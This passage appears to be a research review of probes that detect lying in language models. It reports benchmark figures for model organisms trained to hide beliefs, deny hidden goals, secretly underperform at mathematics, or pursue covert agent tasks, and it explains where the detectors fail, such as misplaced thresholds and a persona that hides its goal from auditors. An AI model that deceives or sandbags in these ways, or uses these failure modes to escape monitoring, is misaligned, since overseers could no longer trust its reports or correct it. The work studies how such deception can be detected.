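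Three of the four detectors did much worse on the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hold a hidden belief and deny it. The researchers measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.5 is chance. The fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, still reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The table gives medians for the other three.

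| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The last detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions rather than its activations. The instruction probe has an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, which suggests that its scores still partly separate lies from honest replies but that the threshold for flagging a lie is in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues set this threshold using ordinary chat replies.

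They also prompted the original models, which had not been fine-tuned, with the instructions about hiding the user's gender. The did-you-lie probe reached 0.85, so its later drop probably comes from the fine-tuning. The other two probes in the table were near chance even on the prompted models. Thresholds were a problem in earlier work too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the figure fell to 73.2%.

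### Lies that follow the rules

Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), collects lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the benchmark's instructed lies as cases where the model has been told to deceive and gets wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. Detectors trained on instructions can do very well when the prompt asks for a lie. Natarajan and colleagues' baseline scored 0.984 on the benchmark's "convincing game", where the model must persuade a user of something false about itself.

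*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested seven kinds of probe on four parts of the benchmark, using Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The second column shows results for a linear probe trained on other kinds of lies. The third shows a ceiling, from a probe trained and tested on the same part while the model answers a question about whether it was deceptive.

| Lie | Trained elsewhere | Trained on the same part |
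|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of a falsehood about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last score is far below chance, and Kretschmar and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B on the same lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to plain fabrications. The compliance result suggests a simpler explanation, that the probe weighs compliance more heavily than truth. A model that denies knowing how to make a weapon is doing what its safety training rewards, while one that admits the knowledge comes closer to breaking a rule. Such a probe would therefore rate the false denial as more honest than the true admission. Labeling errors may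 also contribute, since Cooney and colleagues report them for lies told under pressure about harmful subjects.

More expressive probes helped little here. A probe that could use pairwise combinations of the activation's entries averaged 0.42 across the four parts and two layers, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. But Moustafa and colleagues used only 1,000 examples from their main training dataset, and a more expressive probe may need many more.

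### Larger datasets and more expressive probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. They labeled each transcript by whether the model's last reply contradicts a fact established earlier in the conversation, for instance by claiming success after a tool has reported an error, so they didn't need to work out what each model believes.

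Much of the data uses a design that removes confounders from the did-you-lie contrast. After an honest or deceptive answer, the user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the transcript includes both possible replies.

| First answer | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | honest |
| Honest | No | deceptive |
| Deceptive | Yes | deceptive |
| Deceptive | No | honest |

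Neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label alone. A probe has to combine the two.

The most flexible probe, axial, is a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers at once; others include averages of linear probes. The researchers used them to monitor AI agents doing ordinary tasks while secretly pursuing a task the user hadn't requested. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that reads the agent's actions as text. On the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe flagged between 25 and 28 percentage points more of the harmful phase than a text monitor did, though the researchers set the thresholds on the test data. They counted the steps before an agent began its hidden task as harmless, even though the secret instruction was already present, so the probes couldn't succeed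 merely by recognising that instruction. Performance was still improving at the full training set size.

These probes also detected some lies that nobody could identify from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms, trained an eighth, and asked each about goals it did and didn't have. The models denied both in much the same way, but only their denials of goals they had were false. On five of the eight models, the axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models that hide the user's gender and 0.63 on a model that secretly underperforms at mathematics. The researchers argue that this last model may not believe that it has the goal, and the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but any detector's failure could be excused by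 saying that the model didn't hold the belief.

A simpler method, asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", did about as well on these hidden goals. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe, so the probability that a model admits the lie may carry much of the same information as the probe. But in monitoring agents, the best probes caught more harmful steps than this self-report at a 1% false-alarm rate.

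The improvement over Liars' Bench could come from the larger dataset, the better-balanced labels or the newer models. More expressive probe architectures alone don't explain it, because on most of the larger models the averaged linear probes came within 0.05 of the other probes when monitoring agents. Kimi K3 was an exception, with the averaged linear probes scoring 0.89 and the axial probe 0.98. Even the linear probes combine several layers and several directions, so these results don't show that a single truth direction would be enough.

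The eighth model organism tests whether such a probe follows the persona. When the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. When the prompt identifies the user as a free-tier customer, the model behaves like the original model. The axial probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 on the enterprise tier. The AUROC was 0.75 on the free tier, where the probe flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would probably miss the goal, even with a probe that measured the persona's belief accurately.
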